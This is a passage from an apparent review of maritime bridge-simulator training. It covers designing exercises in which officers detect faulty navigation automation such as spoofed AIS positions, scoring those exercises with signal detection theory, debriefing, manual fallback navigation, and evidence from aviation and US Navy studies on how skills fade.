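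Deck officers could easily learn to detect only the failure they practise. If the gyrocompass drifts in every exercise, they will learn to check the magnetic compass. They will pass the course, but the habit won't help when the satellite position drifts, because both compasses will then be right. Something similar may have happened to the Manawanui's team, who wrongly diagnosed a machinery breakdown soon after discussing drills for one, although the Court of Inquiry's evidence does not prove that the discussion caused the mistake.

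*Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* describes an experiment at Delft in which 21 airline pilots, split into two groups, received a short training with half an hour of flying. The training was unpredictable and varied for one group, and predictable and unvaried for the other. The researchers concluded in 2018 that the unpredictable, varied training had improved the pilots' ability to use what they had learned in an unexpected situation. The two groups did not differ significantly in surprise or performance in the control tests.

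Varied practice helped the pilots with the unexpected event and did no visible harm elsewhere. With about ten pilots in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss on the routine tasks. Handling an aircraft also differs from deciding whether to believe a chart display, when a ship's officer usually has minutes to think and no physical sensation that something has gone wrong.

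Exercises have to vary the kind of failure as well as the instrument that fails. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, which is about drivers whose cars stop steering themselves without warning, cautions that people who repeatedly meet a few kinds of failure may become highly practised at responding to them. Their results then look better than they would on the road.

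A classification of failures can help an instructor check whether a set of exercises really varies. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Skraaning and Jamieson that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, and proposes another based on whether people are using practised skill, applying a rule or reasoning from knowledge. On a bridge, an officer uses skill to notice that the autopilot is steering oddly for the wind, a rule to recognise a trawler's lights and give way, and knowledge to work out that two agreeing displays share one satellite signal. Ten exercises with ten different broken sensors might all test only knowledge.

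### Navigation teams without a reliable satellite position

Maritime researchers have mostly studied how crews cope with degraded systems, and less often whether practising with such systems helps them cope better. In *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, Santos Castro (2022) put navigation teams from the Portuguese navy through a pilotage exercise in a simulator, with one period each of normal satellite signals, spoofing and jamming.

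In the thesis, Santos Castro measured how long the teams took to detect the disruption, how far the ship strayed from its route and how closely it kept to its planned times. Evaluators judged whether the teams followed procedures, and a checklist covered what they did after the disruption. The teams also had to state on a form which equipment depends on satellite signals, which they would need to know to choose a valid cross-check.

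Most of the data on trust, situational awareness and workload came from questionnaires, so they show what team members thought. A navy team that felt confident under spoofing might still have strayed furthest from its route. The Antwerp survey and the Chalmers group discussions also collected opinions, whereas the Newcastle researchers counted how many people recognised a drifting compass.

The study compares signal conditions rather than ways of training, so it can show where existing training fails but not whether practising with spoofing in a simulator helps a team handle it later. The same exercise could test this if half of the teams practised under spoofing, the rest received only a warning, and all of them returned later to face both spoofing and jamming. If the practised teams did better only under spoofing, the Berlin finding that practice helps only with the failure practised would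 hold for navigators too.

### How many failures, how varied and how far apart

Trainees probably need to experience only a few failures. A single wrong diagnosis changed how one group of students checked the aid for the next two hours, and two silent failures in ten led another group to watch a quiet system more closely. Both groups knew afterwards that the aid had failed. An officer who misses a fault and is never told about it will think the watch went well, so the instructor has to reveal every fault after the exercise, including those that did no damage.

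Extra exercises are more useful if they introduce new kinds of failure than if they repeat one kind. A course would need at least one false sensor input, one missed or misclassified vessel, one poor recommendation from correct data and one wrong mode. Presenting each of these in two different forms would take eight exercises, and mixing in eight fault-free watches would bring the total to 16. At half an hour each, they would take eight hours in the simulator. This is a guess at a sensible amount, and no experiment has tested it. Some of the fault-free watches should include something odd but harmless, such as a heading a few degrees off the track because of a current, so that officers also practise checking a doubt and then carrying on.

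The evidence is weakest on how long the effects of practice last. The Berlin students took their test within hours of practising. In the 2016 experiment, people took the test a week later, and the kind of failure they had practised with still affected how they handled a wrong diagnosis, although differences in trust disappeared during the test. A week is short compared with the months an officer may spend at sea after a course.

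General research on memory suggests that people retain more when they spread practice over several sessions, so practising with eight faults over a few weeks should work better than practising with all eight in a day. A later refresher should open with an ordinary-looking watch and an unannounced fault, before anyone mentions automation. The instructor would then see what the officer had retained, and could use results from enough officers to work out how long the interval between refreshers can safely be.

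## Building and scoring an exercise

This example exercise is a 45-minute watch in a full-mission simulator. A container ship is heading north on autopilot at 18 knots, in daylight and clear weather, with one officer on the bridge and a collision-avoidance adviser running. The officer will meet two other ships. The adviser gives sound advice that looks odd for the first ship, and reassuring advice for the second that would lead to a collision if followed. Nobody has tested this exercise on officers, but it illustrates the decisions an instructor has to make.

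Most of that work is still manual. Prasad (2026), a lecturer at SUNY Maritime College in New York, writes in the sponsored article *How Algorithms Are Transforming Bridge Simulator Training* that instructors can change the weather, visibility, current, traffic and time of day, but cannot yet buy a tool that builds a scenario from a course's learning objectives. Accident reports are a good starting point for a scenario. Bantan (2025) used them to create a collision scenario for *Enhancing Maritime Simulator Training for Safety Critical Situations*, and ran a pilot study before the main experiments.

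### The fault and the evidence against it

The second ship is crossing from starboard, heading west at 24 knots. When she is six miles away on a bearing of 053 degrees, the two ships are closing at 30 knots and will collide in 12 minutes. The officer's ship has to give way. But the other ship's AIS broadcasts a position one mile east of her true one. The adviser relies on AIS, so it calculates that she will pass 0.6 miles astern. That is outside its half-mile limit, so it recommends holding course and speed.

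The instructor must now check that the officer has a fair chance of finding this out. The textbook cue is a compass bearing that doesn't change, but it is weak here. Even if the ship were going to pass 0.6 miles astern, her bearing would change by less than one degree in the first two minutes, which few officers could distinguish from no change.

The radar provides a much better cue. It shows an echo at 6.0 miles, bearing 053, and an AIS symbol at 6.8 miles, bearing 058, for what should be one ship. A visual compass bearing is also 053, which supports the echo. By the time the ship is three miles away, the bearings of the echo and the AIS symbol differ by nine degrees.

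Two simulator settings could spoil the exercise. If the radar tracks every echo automatically, its collision alarm will sound and the officer will have nothing to notice. If it merges the echo with the AIS symbol, the mismatch between them may disappear. The instructor should therefore leave the echo visible but untracked, so that the officer can select it to get its CPA.

### Odd advice, paperwork and timing

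The first encounter comes 20 minutes earlier. A slow tanker is ahead, and the adviser recommends overtaking her by turning to port. The advice is sound because the COLREGs do not prescribe a side for overtaking in open water and the chart shows a shoal close to starboard. It looks suspicious, however, because officers generally prefer to turn to starboard.

Advice can also look odd because the software uses fewer criteria than the officer does. In the first experiment in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), the aid recommended whichever turn gave the greatest separation from the other ship. The second experiment added efficiency and procedure to the aid's criteria. An instructor who borrows such cases needs to check that the odd recommendation is sound, preferably by asking a second experienced navigator who has not seen the answer.

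The officer also has to fill in a port form, make log entries and answer a radio call. A few harmless alarms sound at irregular intervals, so that the officer cannot mistake an important alarm for the next in a regular series, as was possible at Newcastle.

Adding another hazard to this exercise, such as an unlit boat or a yacht not transmitting AIS, would make the result harder to interpret, because an officer who turned late might have been busy with the extra vessel. Missing AIS would be a good fault for a separate exercise. *The Use of Eye-Tracking in Maritime Simulator-Based Training* (Bouyssou Chen, Nylin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study at Turku in Finland that included ships without AIS to detect participants who relied on it too heavily.

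To hide the timing, the instructor places this watch among nine others, each with two recommendations. Five watches contain one faulty recommendation, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, and five contain none. Five of the 20 recommendations are therefore faulty, far more than an officer would meet at sea. The instructor gives the same briefing every time. With ten minutes for briefing and ten for debriefing, as at Turku, the set takes nearly 11 hours per officer, so an owner would probably spread it over several visits.

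### Can an officer pass without noticing?

Before any officer sees the exercise, the instructor should try to score well on it without using any judgement. The idea comes from *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which is about testing how well employees work with an AI assistant. The researchers, who are developing such a test commercially, tried "cheap strategies" such as pasting the whole task into the assistant and submitting its reply. Ten of their 16 questions defeated, or were designed to defeat, the simplest version of that strategy. Only three of those ten held up in every condition against the strongest such strategies the researchers could construct.

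The easiest strategy is to accept every recommendation, but this ends in a collision with the second ship. Rejecting every recommendation also fails, because the officer refuses a sound way past the tanker. A third strategy, turning to starboard for every ship, is easier to overlook. It avoids the second ship even if the officer notices no fault, so a less careful instructor would give full marks. The exercise includes a shoal beside the tanker so that this strategy fails there.

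Peh and colleagues also require that a careful person can get full marks, which rules out questions that are hard only because they can't be answered. In a bridge exercise, a colleague who knows about the fault should run the watch and confirm that the evidence is visible early enough to act on.

### Dividing up 12 minutes

The instructor next sets the safe limits. At Turku, participants had to keep a CPA of half a mile and a TCPA of more than ten minutes. The half-mile limit suits this exercise. The ten-minute limit can be reasonable for visible traffic, but it is unsuitable for the hidden fault here because it would leave the officer only two minutes after the ship reached six miles. The fastest participant in the 2025 Newcastle experiment took more than six minutes to notice a fault, although that fault developed slowly.

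It makes more sense to work back from the half-mile limit. Suppose the ship takes about a minute to respond to the helm, and the other ship holds her course and speed. If the officer orders a turn to starboard t minutes before the collision, the CPA in miles will be roughly:

30-degree turn: CPA ≈ 0.1 × (t − 1)

60-degree turn: CPA ≈ 0.2 × (t − 1)

A 30-degree turn therefore takes six minutes to produce a half-mile pass, and a 60-degree turn takes three and a half. An instructor would replace the one-minute allowance with turning data for the simulated ship, because big ships swing wide and lose speed. One reasonable way to divide the 12 minutes is as follows.

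| Stage | Minutes | Range at the end | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 | 4.5 miles | Sees that the echo and the AIS symbol are apart |
| Checking | 2 | 3.5 miles | Takes a compass bearing and has the radar track the echo |
| Deciding | 1 | 3.0 miles | Chooses a turn and confirms that the water to starboard is clear |
| Manoeuvring | 6 | – | Turns, then watches whether the bearing and CPA change |

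With this timing, a 60-degree turn gives a CPA of about one mile.

Now suppose the officer notices the mismatch only when the ship is two miles away, with four minutes left. The same two-minute check and one-minute decision would leave one minute, and the officer's own ship would barely begin to turn in that time. To pass half a mile clear, the officer must order a 60-degree turn within about 30 seconds. That is enough time to glance at the echo and out of the window, but not to wait for the radar to work out a steady track.

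The right amount of checking therefore depends on how much time is left. Turning without checking is hasty at five miles, but insisting on a full diagnosis at two miles risks a collision. It would be worth running the exercise at both distances, using a rain shower to hide the second ship until she is close in the two-mile version, to see whether officers shorten their checks when they have to.

### When to call the master

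Calling the master also takes time. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a survey published in September 2025, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency, with some answers as high as ten. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

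If the officer calls as soon as the echo and symbol disagree, three minutes into the encounter, a typical master will be ready at about six minutes, just when the turn is due. If the officer calls when the other ship is two miles away, the master will be ready with about one minute left. In that case, the officer has to start the turn first and call during it.

The masters also recalled their most stressful call, which was most often about collision avoidance. They had 8.1 minutes on average to deal with the problem. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that officers may have called too late, since masters would otherwise find such encounters fairly routine. Of the 37 masters who rated that call, 27 thought the officer's handover was effective, but only 18 thought the bridge alarms were. These are a small group's estimates from memory, so an instructor should use three minutes as a starting point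 and also run the exercise with a master who takes five.

### Scoring 20 recommendations

Suppose two officers have each rejected four of the five faulty recommendations after ten watches. The selective officer has also rejected three of the 15 sound recommendations, while the suspicious officer has rejected nine. A score that counts only detected faults would rate them equally.

Counting all the correct decisions doesn't solve the problem, because an officer who accepts everything does nearly as well as the selective officer while missing every fault. The selective officer gets 16 of 20 decisions right and the suspicious officer gets 10. The officer who accepts everything gets 15 right, because most of the advice is sound.

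Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and lights, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one answer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the share of faulty recommendations that the officer rejects, and F the share of sound ones. Then:

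d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of zero means the officer cannot tell faulty advice from sound advice, and higher values mean the officer can tell them apart better. A negative c means the officer leans towards rejecting advice, and a positive c means the officer leans towards accepting it.

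For the selective officer, H is 4/5 and F is 3/15:

d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.68

c = −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.84) = 0

For the suspicious officer, H is again 4/5 but F is 9/15, and z(0.6) is 0.25:

d′ = 0.84 − 0.25 ≈ 0.59

c = −0.5 × (0.84 + 0.25) ≈ −0.55

| Officer | Faulty advice rejected | Sound advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 4 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 16 of 20 | 1.68 |
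| Suspicious | 4 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 20 | 0.59 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 20 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 20 | 0 |

If an instructor showed each officer one faulty and one sound recommendation side by side, the selective officer would pick out the faulty one about 88% of the time and the suspicious officer about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The American students who followed 72% of correct turn advice and 68% of wrong advice would, as a group, have a d′ of about 0.1.

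These calculations assume that the officer's sense of doubt follows a normal curve of the same width for faulty and for sound advice. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that an examiner can't test this assumption from accept-or-reject decisions alone. The examiner could test it if officers also rated their confidence in each decision.

### How suspicious should an officer be?

There is no single correct value of c, because it depends on what a mistake costs. Peh and colleagues use a standard result for the best threshold. In a simplified form:

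threshold = (sound recommendations ÷ faulty ones) × (cost of acting needlessly ÷ cost of missing a fault)

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the recommendation is faulty than if it is sound before the officer should act. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is faulty. If missing a fault is 10,000 times as bad as a needless look at the radar, the threshold for looking is about 0.1, and the officer should look at the slightest doubt. If missing a fault is only 100 times as bad as a needless large turn in traffic, the threshold for turning is about 10, and the officer needs fairly strong evidence before turning.

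The cost figures are invented, but they show why an assessor should record checks and rejections separately. An officer who doubts the port turn around the tanker, checks the chart and then makes the turn has acted correctly, and counting that check as a false alarm would teach officers not to check.

### How little five out of five proves

Five faulty recommendations are too few to estimate an officer's detection rate precisely. An officer who catches only 55% of faults in the long run would still catch all five about once in 20 attempts, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A score of five out of five therefore gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of only about 55% on the officer's true detection rate. For four out of five, the bound is about 34%.

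By the same standard, an officer would have to catch 29 faults in a row to show that they catch more than 90% of faults. With one fault in every four recommendations, that would take 116 recommendations, or 58 watches like those described here. Even this is enough only if catching one fault does not affect the chance of catching the next, but an officer who has just found one will be watching for another.

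A perfect score also breaks the formula for d′, because z(1) is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe several remedies. One that works reasonably well is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of recommendations, separately for each kind of recommendation. The selective officer's d′ then falls from 1.68 to 1.45. Catching the fifth fault as well would raise it to 2.16, so a single recommendation can change the score substantially.

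Such a score is useful for choosing what an officer practises next and for comparing courses, where an assessor can combine the results of many officers. An employer should not use the score to pass or fail an officer.

### Recognition, diagnosis and recovery

A discrimination score doesn't show when the officer realised that something was wrong or what happened next. The assessor needs at least three more measurements to find that out, and each can be misleading.

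The first measure is recognition time, from the moment the faulty recommendation appears to the officer's first clear response. Officers may notice a problem well before they say or do anything, so the recorded time is often too long. Officers who never notice have no recognition time. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* assigned participants who never reacted 1,050 seconds, the full time from the fault to the end of the exercise. Since there were 42 of them among the 60 participants, the overall average had to be at least 735 seconds, however quickly the others responded. It is clearer to report how many officers noticed and, separately, how long they took.

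Diagnosis means correctly identifying the fault, which here is an error in the other ship's broadcast position. An officer who blames the radar has misdiagnosed the fault, even if the ship turns the right way. Remarks and actions during the watch, such as deciding to go by the radar echo, are better evidence than answers to the assessor's questions afterwards. People are good at working out an explanation once they know there was something to explain.

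Recovery is the easiest to measure because the simulator records both ships' true positions. The assessor can record the true CPA, the size of the turn and whether the ship came close to anything else. But a safe pass may come from luck or habit, as with the officer who always turns to starboard, or may happen because the instructor let the other ship take avoiding action. Some officers will also notice the fault promptly and reject the advice, but then handle the ship badly without it.

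### Where officers look

Eye tracking could help explain a late reaction. Bouyssou Chen and colleagues fitted trackers to seven students and two experienced navigators during 45-minute exercises in heavy traffic. The students spent 68% of the time looking at the radar and 18% looking out of the windows, while the experienced navigators spent 50% and 41%. However, the researchers found no clear relation between where the students looked and the marks their instructor gave them.

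Whether the officer looked at the echo, and then at the ship itself, in the minutes after the adviser recommended holding course is probably a better measure than total looking time. In this exercise, the best evidence is on the radar, so an officer with the students' habits might do well, but the same habits could be dangerous if the fault were an untracked fishing boat. Bouyssou Chen and colleagues likewise suggest studying particular situations instead of the overall pattern. An eye tracker shows only where the officer looked, though, and people can look straight at a discrepancy without noticing it.

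Heart rate and brain activity are even harder to interpret. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed such signals because it was unclear which could replace direct questions about what a person knows.

### Pausing the simulation

Instructors can test an officer's situational awareness directly by stopping the exercise and asking questions. The best-known version of this method is the Situational Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. The instructor freezes the simulation at a moment chosen in advance and asks what is around the ship, what it means and what will happen next, then compares the officer's answers with the true situation in the simulator.

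Bury, Khalique and Kaminski (2024) report in *Bridging the gap* that Liverpool John Moores University spent 18 months trying different ways to assess situational awareness in cadets and junior officers, and found this method the most effective. They give no results showing how much more effective it was.

Useful questions about the crossing ship would be where she is, which ship must give way and how close she will pass. An officer who answers "0.6 miles astern" has read the display correctly, but the display is wrong, so the instructor must mark the answers against the ships' true positions. Participants could answer parts of the Newcastle questionnaire from the displays, and it did not distinguish those who had found the fault from those who had not.

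The weakness of this method is that the questions can act as hints. An officer who is asked how close the ship on the starboard bow will pass will watch that ship much more closely when the exercise resumes. Bury and colleagues acknowledge that pauses also break the realism of the simulator and may change how trainees think. The simplest solution is to pause only in watches that do not count towards recognition time, or to end the watch at the pause. Fault-free watches need pauses too, or officers will learn that a pause signals a fault.

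Good answers do not guarantee good ship-handling either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)* combined 87 studies from many kinds of work and found only a moderate association between situational awareness and performance. Bury and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that officers who answer well in a Liverpool simulator do better at sea.

### Speaking up on the bridge

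So far the officer has been alone, but when a master or pilot is also on the bridge, someone may notice the fault and say nothing, or describe it too vaguely for anyone to act. Bridge resource management (BRM), training in teamwork, communication and the use of all available information, already teaches officers to challenge doubtful decisions. Christie (2026), in *Maritime Training*, argues that agreeing with this in a classroom is weak evidence of what people do under pressure. He is a training director whose company has worked with more than 300 deck officers over three years, so he has wide experience but also a commercial interest.

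Christie contrasts "Something doesn't look right" with a message that gives an observation, explains why it matters and proposes a next step. In this exercise, the officer might say: "The radar echo is a mile from the AIS symbol and her bearing is 053. We may be on a collision course. I recommend coming to starboard now." The master could usefully reply, in Christie's words, "Show me what you're seeing".

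In a team version of the watch, an instructor can play the master and make the challenge harder. When the officer first speaks, the master glances at the adviser and answers that it shows a clear pass. The officer then has to repeat the concern with the evidence. The master must give every officer the same reply, or the scores will partly depend on the instructor's mood. Medical schools solve this problem with trained actors who present the same history to every student, a precedent Peh and colleagues also cite.

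Christie suggests noting when someone detected the deviation, when they voiced it, how others acknowledged it and whether the team changed its plan. These times can reveal a problem that does not show in the final CPA. If the officer sees the mismatch at 4.5 miles but does not speak until 3 miles, the team has lost three minutes, a quarter of the total, through hesitation, which more practice at reading the radar would not fix.

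Officers will sometimes challenge sound advice, such as the port turn around the tanker. The master should thank them and explain the shoal, because an officer who is embarrassed for asking about the tanker may not speak up about the crossing ship 20 minutes later. The assessor should not count the question as a rejection of the advice.

The exercise also needs a clear rule for when an officer must act rather than just speak up. The master's standing orders might tell a lone officer to call the master at the first unexplained disagreement about a ship within six miles, and to turn without waiting for the master once that ship is within three miles. These distances suit this encounter but would be wrong for a busy strait. Instructors should use the ship's own orders where they can, since a course that teaches a different rule will confuse the crew.

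### The debrief

In a November opinion article, *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes four questions for discussing a doubtful AI alert. They are sensible, but he offers no evidence that a debrief built on them works better than any other. Reworded for this exercise, they might produce the following answers.

| Question | A good answer after this watch |
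|---|---|
| What exactly did the system report? | If both ships hold course and speed, the other will pass 0.6 miles astern |
| Which observations would confirm or contradict it? | The radar echo and a compass bearing taken by eye, but not a second screen showing the same AIS data |
| What is still unknown? | Why the broadcast position is wrong, and whether the other ship will hold her course |
| When must the officer or master with authority hear about it? | As soon as the echo and symbol disagree, or after starting the turn if time is short |

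Tsipursky also outlines a drill in which the instructor shows a trainee a reassuring summary, then supplies a conflicting observation and asks for an explanation. The drill is good practice in reasoning about a disagreement and needs only a classroom. However, the trainee doesn't have to find the conflicting observation, which is the step at which most of the Newcastle participants failed.

The officer should describe the watch before the instructor reveals the fault or replays the recording. Once officers have seen the echo and the symbol a mile apart on the replay, they will find it hard to remember what they had noticed at the time. At Turku, the researchers used the debrief to record what each participant had intended, which helped them understand the decisions.

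The replay can then show the true positions beside the adviser's prediction, with the times at which the officer noticed, checked, decided and turned. If the officer was slow to speak, the instructor can ask what made speaking up difficult and what the officer assumed the others already knew, two of the questions Christie uses. The instructor should discuss the tanker as much as the crossing ship, because an officer who accepted the port turn without looking at the chart got the right answer by luck and needs to know that.

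Afterwards, the officer can rerun the last 12 minutes and practise the turn. The rerun should not count towards the score, because the officer now knows which ship to watch.

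## Keeping manual navigation skills usable

An officer who rejects a faulty recommendation must use manual fallback, which means navigating, judging collision risk and steering without the failed system. Students on a Polish training ship, the Horyzont II, had to do this in March 2025, when someone jammed GPS in the Gulf of Gdańsk while visibility was down to about two miles.

In *Modern Navigation Challenges*, Kerbrat and Pietraszkiewicz describe how the instructor and the officer of the watch saw that the ship's movement according to GPS no longer matched her heading and speed log. The nine students on watch were following the route on the ECDIS and noticed nothing until the two men told them. When the students heard that the GPS receivers would be switched off, they were confused and asked how to carry on. After several minutes of explanation, they navigated by radar, buoys and the coast,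 and the rest of the watch went well, although GPS did not return to normal. A different group had a similar experience a week later.

This instructor's account includes no measurements, but the order of events shows that after two and a half years of study, the students could use the manual methods and didn't think of them until prompted.

### What each technique replaces

| Technique | What it replaces | What it still depends on |
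|---|---|---|
| Visual fix | Satellite position | A clear view of charted objects and a sound compass |
| Radar fix | Satellite position | Radar, and charted objects that the officer can identify on it |
| Parallel indexing | The ECDIS display of distance off track | Radar, heading, and a line worked out in advance |
| Dead reckoning | Satellite position between fixes | A sound last fix, heading, speed, time and an estimate of the current |
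| Compass bearings of a ship | The adviser's judgement of collision risk | Seeing the ship, and time for several bearings |
| Hand steering | The autopilot | The steering gear, a heading reference and someone free to steer |
| Reasoning from the COLREGs | The recommended manoeuvre | Recognising the other vessel, and knowing where the safe water is |

For a visual fix, the officer takes compass bearings of two or more charted objects. Each bearing gives a line through the object, and the ship is where the lines cross. A third bearing helps reveal errors, because the three lines form a large triangle when something is wrong. An error of one degree in a bearing moves its line by about 0.09 miles when the object is 5 miles away.

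Radar ranges work the same way, with circles instead of lines. They don't need a compass, so they are better when the heading is in doubt.

Parallel indexing is quicker to read. In the earlier spoofing example, the officer would draw a line on the radar 5 miles to the right of the ship and parallel to the planned track. If the ship stays on track, the headland's echo should slide down that line as the ship passes. If false signals drew the ship a mile off track, the echo would be a mile inside the line, which a busy officer can see at a glance. The line doesn't show how far the ship has moved along the track.

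The error in dead reckoning grows steadily. A half-knot current that the officer has not allowed for adds half a mile an hour, and a three-degree heading error at 12 knots adds about 0.6 miles an hour. The starting point must be a fix that the officer confirmed independently, because a position recorded after the spoofing began would carry the false offset into every later estimate.

Bearings of another ship show whether there is a risk of collision, but not when it would happen. An officer can work out the time from radar ranges, without satellite data or AIS. In the first crossing encounter described earlier, the other ship is 8.5 miles away on a bearing of 045 degrees. Six minutes later she is 6.8 miles away on the same bearing. She is closing by 1.7 miles every six minutes, so the ships will meet after four more intervals, or 24 minutes.

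Steering by hand bypasses the autopilot, but the helmsman can still follow a false heading. If the gyrocompass is suspect, the helmsman needs to steer by the magnetic compass, a second gyrocompass or a mark on the shore.

Without an adviser, the officer also has to work out which rule applies. When ships can't see each other in fog, there is no give-way or stand-on vessel, and an officer who has mostly practised clear-weather crossings may apply the wrong rule.

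### A takeover in five steps

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots with her autopilot linked to the ECDIS. For an hour, a spoofer has been shifting her reported position west at one knot. The ECDIS shows her on her track, 5 miles from a headland and 3 miles from a shoal to starboard. The radar range to the headland is 4 miles, so the shoal is 2 miles away. Another ship is 6 miles off on the starboard bow.

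To stabilise the ship, the officer takes the autopilot out of track-following mode and orders a heading of 000 degrees. The autopilot has been steering about 005 degrees to stay on the false track, and on that heading the ship would keep approaching the shoal. The officer then compares the gyrocompass with the magnetic compass, and checks the mode indicator and rudder to confirm that the ship is obeying. The Manawanui's team skipped that last check. If the danger were closer, the officer would first slow down or turn towards water known to be deep.

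The officer calls the master for help and calls a second person to steer or keep a lookout. The master will typically need about three minutes to be ready. A useful call includes the uncertainty: "Radar puts us a mile east of the ECDIS position. I'm off track control and steering 000. There's a ship on the starboard bow at six miles."

An officer who suspects the satellite position deselects it on the ECDIS and radar, and lets the chart run on dead reckoning from the last confirmed fix. Simply deciding to ignore the false position is less effective because, as Shaw (2025) points out in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, the precise ECDIS picture remains compelling even to mariners who suspect an error. Losing the satellite input may also set off several alarms at once. In live trials described by Shaw, the noise briefly overwhelmed the crew, so one person should deal with the alarms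 while another watches the ship. The ship's AIS may still be broadcasting the false position, so the officer should report this by radio.

Most of the Newcastle participants who called the captain about the drifting gyrocompass skipped this step and left the autopilot following it.

A lone officer should establish position and traffic independently, starting with the traffic, because the other ship could be about 20 minutes away and the shoal is no longer getting closer. The officer gets the CPA from the radar echo and takes visual bearings. Arora (2026), a loss-prevention director at the insurer UK P&I Club, advises caution with AIS here because the same interference may affect other ships.

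Suppose the bearing is steady and the officer has to give way. A 60-degree turn to starboard held for six minutes would take the ship about a mile east. The ECDIS position would then show 2 miles of water before the shoal, when there is actually only one. The officer therefore needs at least a quick radar fix before turning, and should check the depth against the chart. If there seems to be too little room, the officer could also slow down.

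The officer can restore the automation in stages. An autopilot that only holds a heading doesn't use the satellite position, so the officer can switch it back on once the compasses agree, which frees a crew member from steering. An adviser that can work from radar tracks alone could come next. Track-following should come last, after the satellite position has matched several fixes taken over, say, half an hour. A signal that looks normal again is weak evidence, because a spoofed signal looks normal too.

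Receivers that use several satellite systems, which Arora sensibly recommends, would help less against jamming than one might expect. On the second day that the Horyzont II experienced jamming, a receiver ashore recorded weaker signals from all four systems at once.

### Pilots kept their hands and lost their place

Aviation has better evidence on which of these skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator at a NASA research centre. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

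The 16 pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but largely intact. When they flew into an unfamiliar airport without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, they missed seven of 48 speed targets, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, and went off course once. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks, which required them to navigate by radio beacons without the computer that normally tracks the route. Fifteen of the 16 tuned and reached the first beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one completed the exercise without a significant error. The others lost track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

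The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but despite their experience only 11 checked another altimeter. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who made no check.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. They suggest that following along mentally while the computer navigates may preserve the skill. That may be right, but the finding is a correlation among 16 pilots, and it is just as possible that the attentive pilots were already better navigators.

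Forgetting is the most likely explanation for this result, because the pilots all said they had trained thoroughly on radio beacons and none had practised lately. But the researchers tested them only once, so they did not measure a decline in skill. A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues gives stronger evidence of decay. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control skills held up well, but they got significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

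If skills fade on ships as they do in aircraft, an officer will still be able to take a bearing or turn a wheel after a long gap in practice, but will first lose the ability to choose which objects to use, carry a position forward and know which light should appear next. Casner and colleagues add that hand skills last only if people learned them well to begin with.

### The US Navy's 2018 checks

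Many young US naval officers apparently lacked basic seamanship skills in 2018. The year before, collisions involving two American destroyers, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, had killed 17 sailors. Between January and March 2018, the Navy tested 164 randomly chosen officers of the deck, its equivalent of officers of the watch, in bridge simulators. Examiners had no concerns about 27 of them, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29, according to Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018).

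The officers had trouble using radar, and trouble applying the collision regulations, especially in poor visibility. Most kept clear of other ships, but those who got into a close encounter were "often ill-equipped to take immediate action". According to an internal Navy message quoted by Navy Times, the officers had a firm grasp of the rules themselves. That is hard to reconcile with *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019), which analysed the same tests and reports low pass rates on the written rules exam, where the pass mark was 90%.

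The evidence points more towards skills that the officers had never acquired than towards the decline in seamanship suggested by news coverage at the time. The Navy had deliberately tested its "most junior qualified officers", an admiral told The Washington Times (2018). In GAO's *Navy Readiness*, a 2019 report by the US Congress's audit office, officers in one discussion group said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea. Officers whose ships were under repair also had little chance to practise. The Navy gave the same test to 18 newcomers with no sea experience who had taken a trial version of a new ship-driving course. In some cases they outperformed qualified officers with more than a year at sea.

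Cunha and Dearth found that officers with more than 60 days of watches as officer of the deck were 15 percentage points more likely to pass than those with fewer, after adjusting for other differences. This is consistent with some officers having had too little initial practice. The study could barely test whether skills decay, because its only measure of recent practice was the time since an officer's last BRM course, which made no clear difference. The grading was also rough. A single senior examiner covered each port, so a low pass rate at a port could reflect harsh grading rather than weaker officers.

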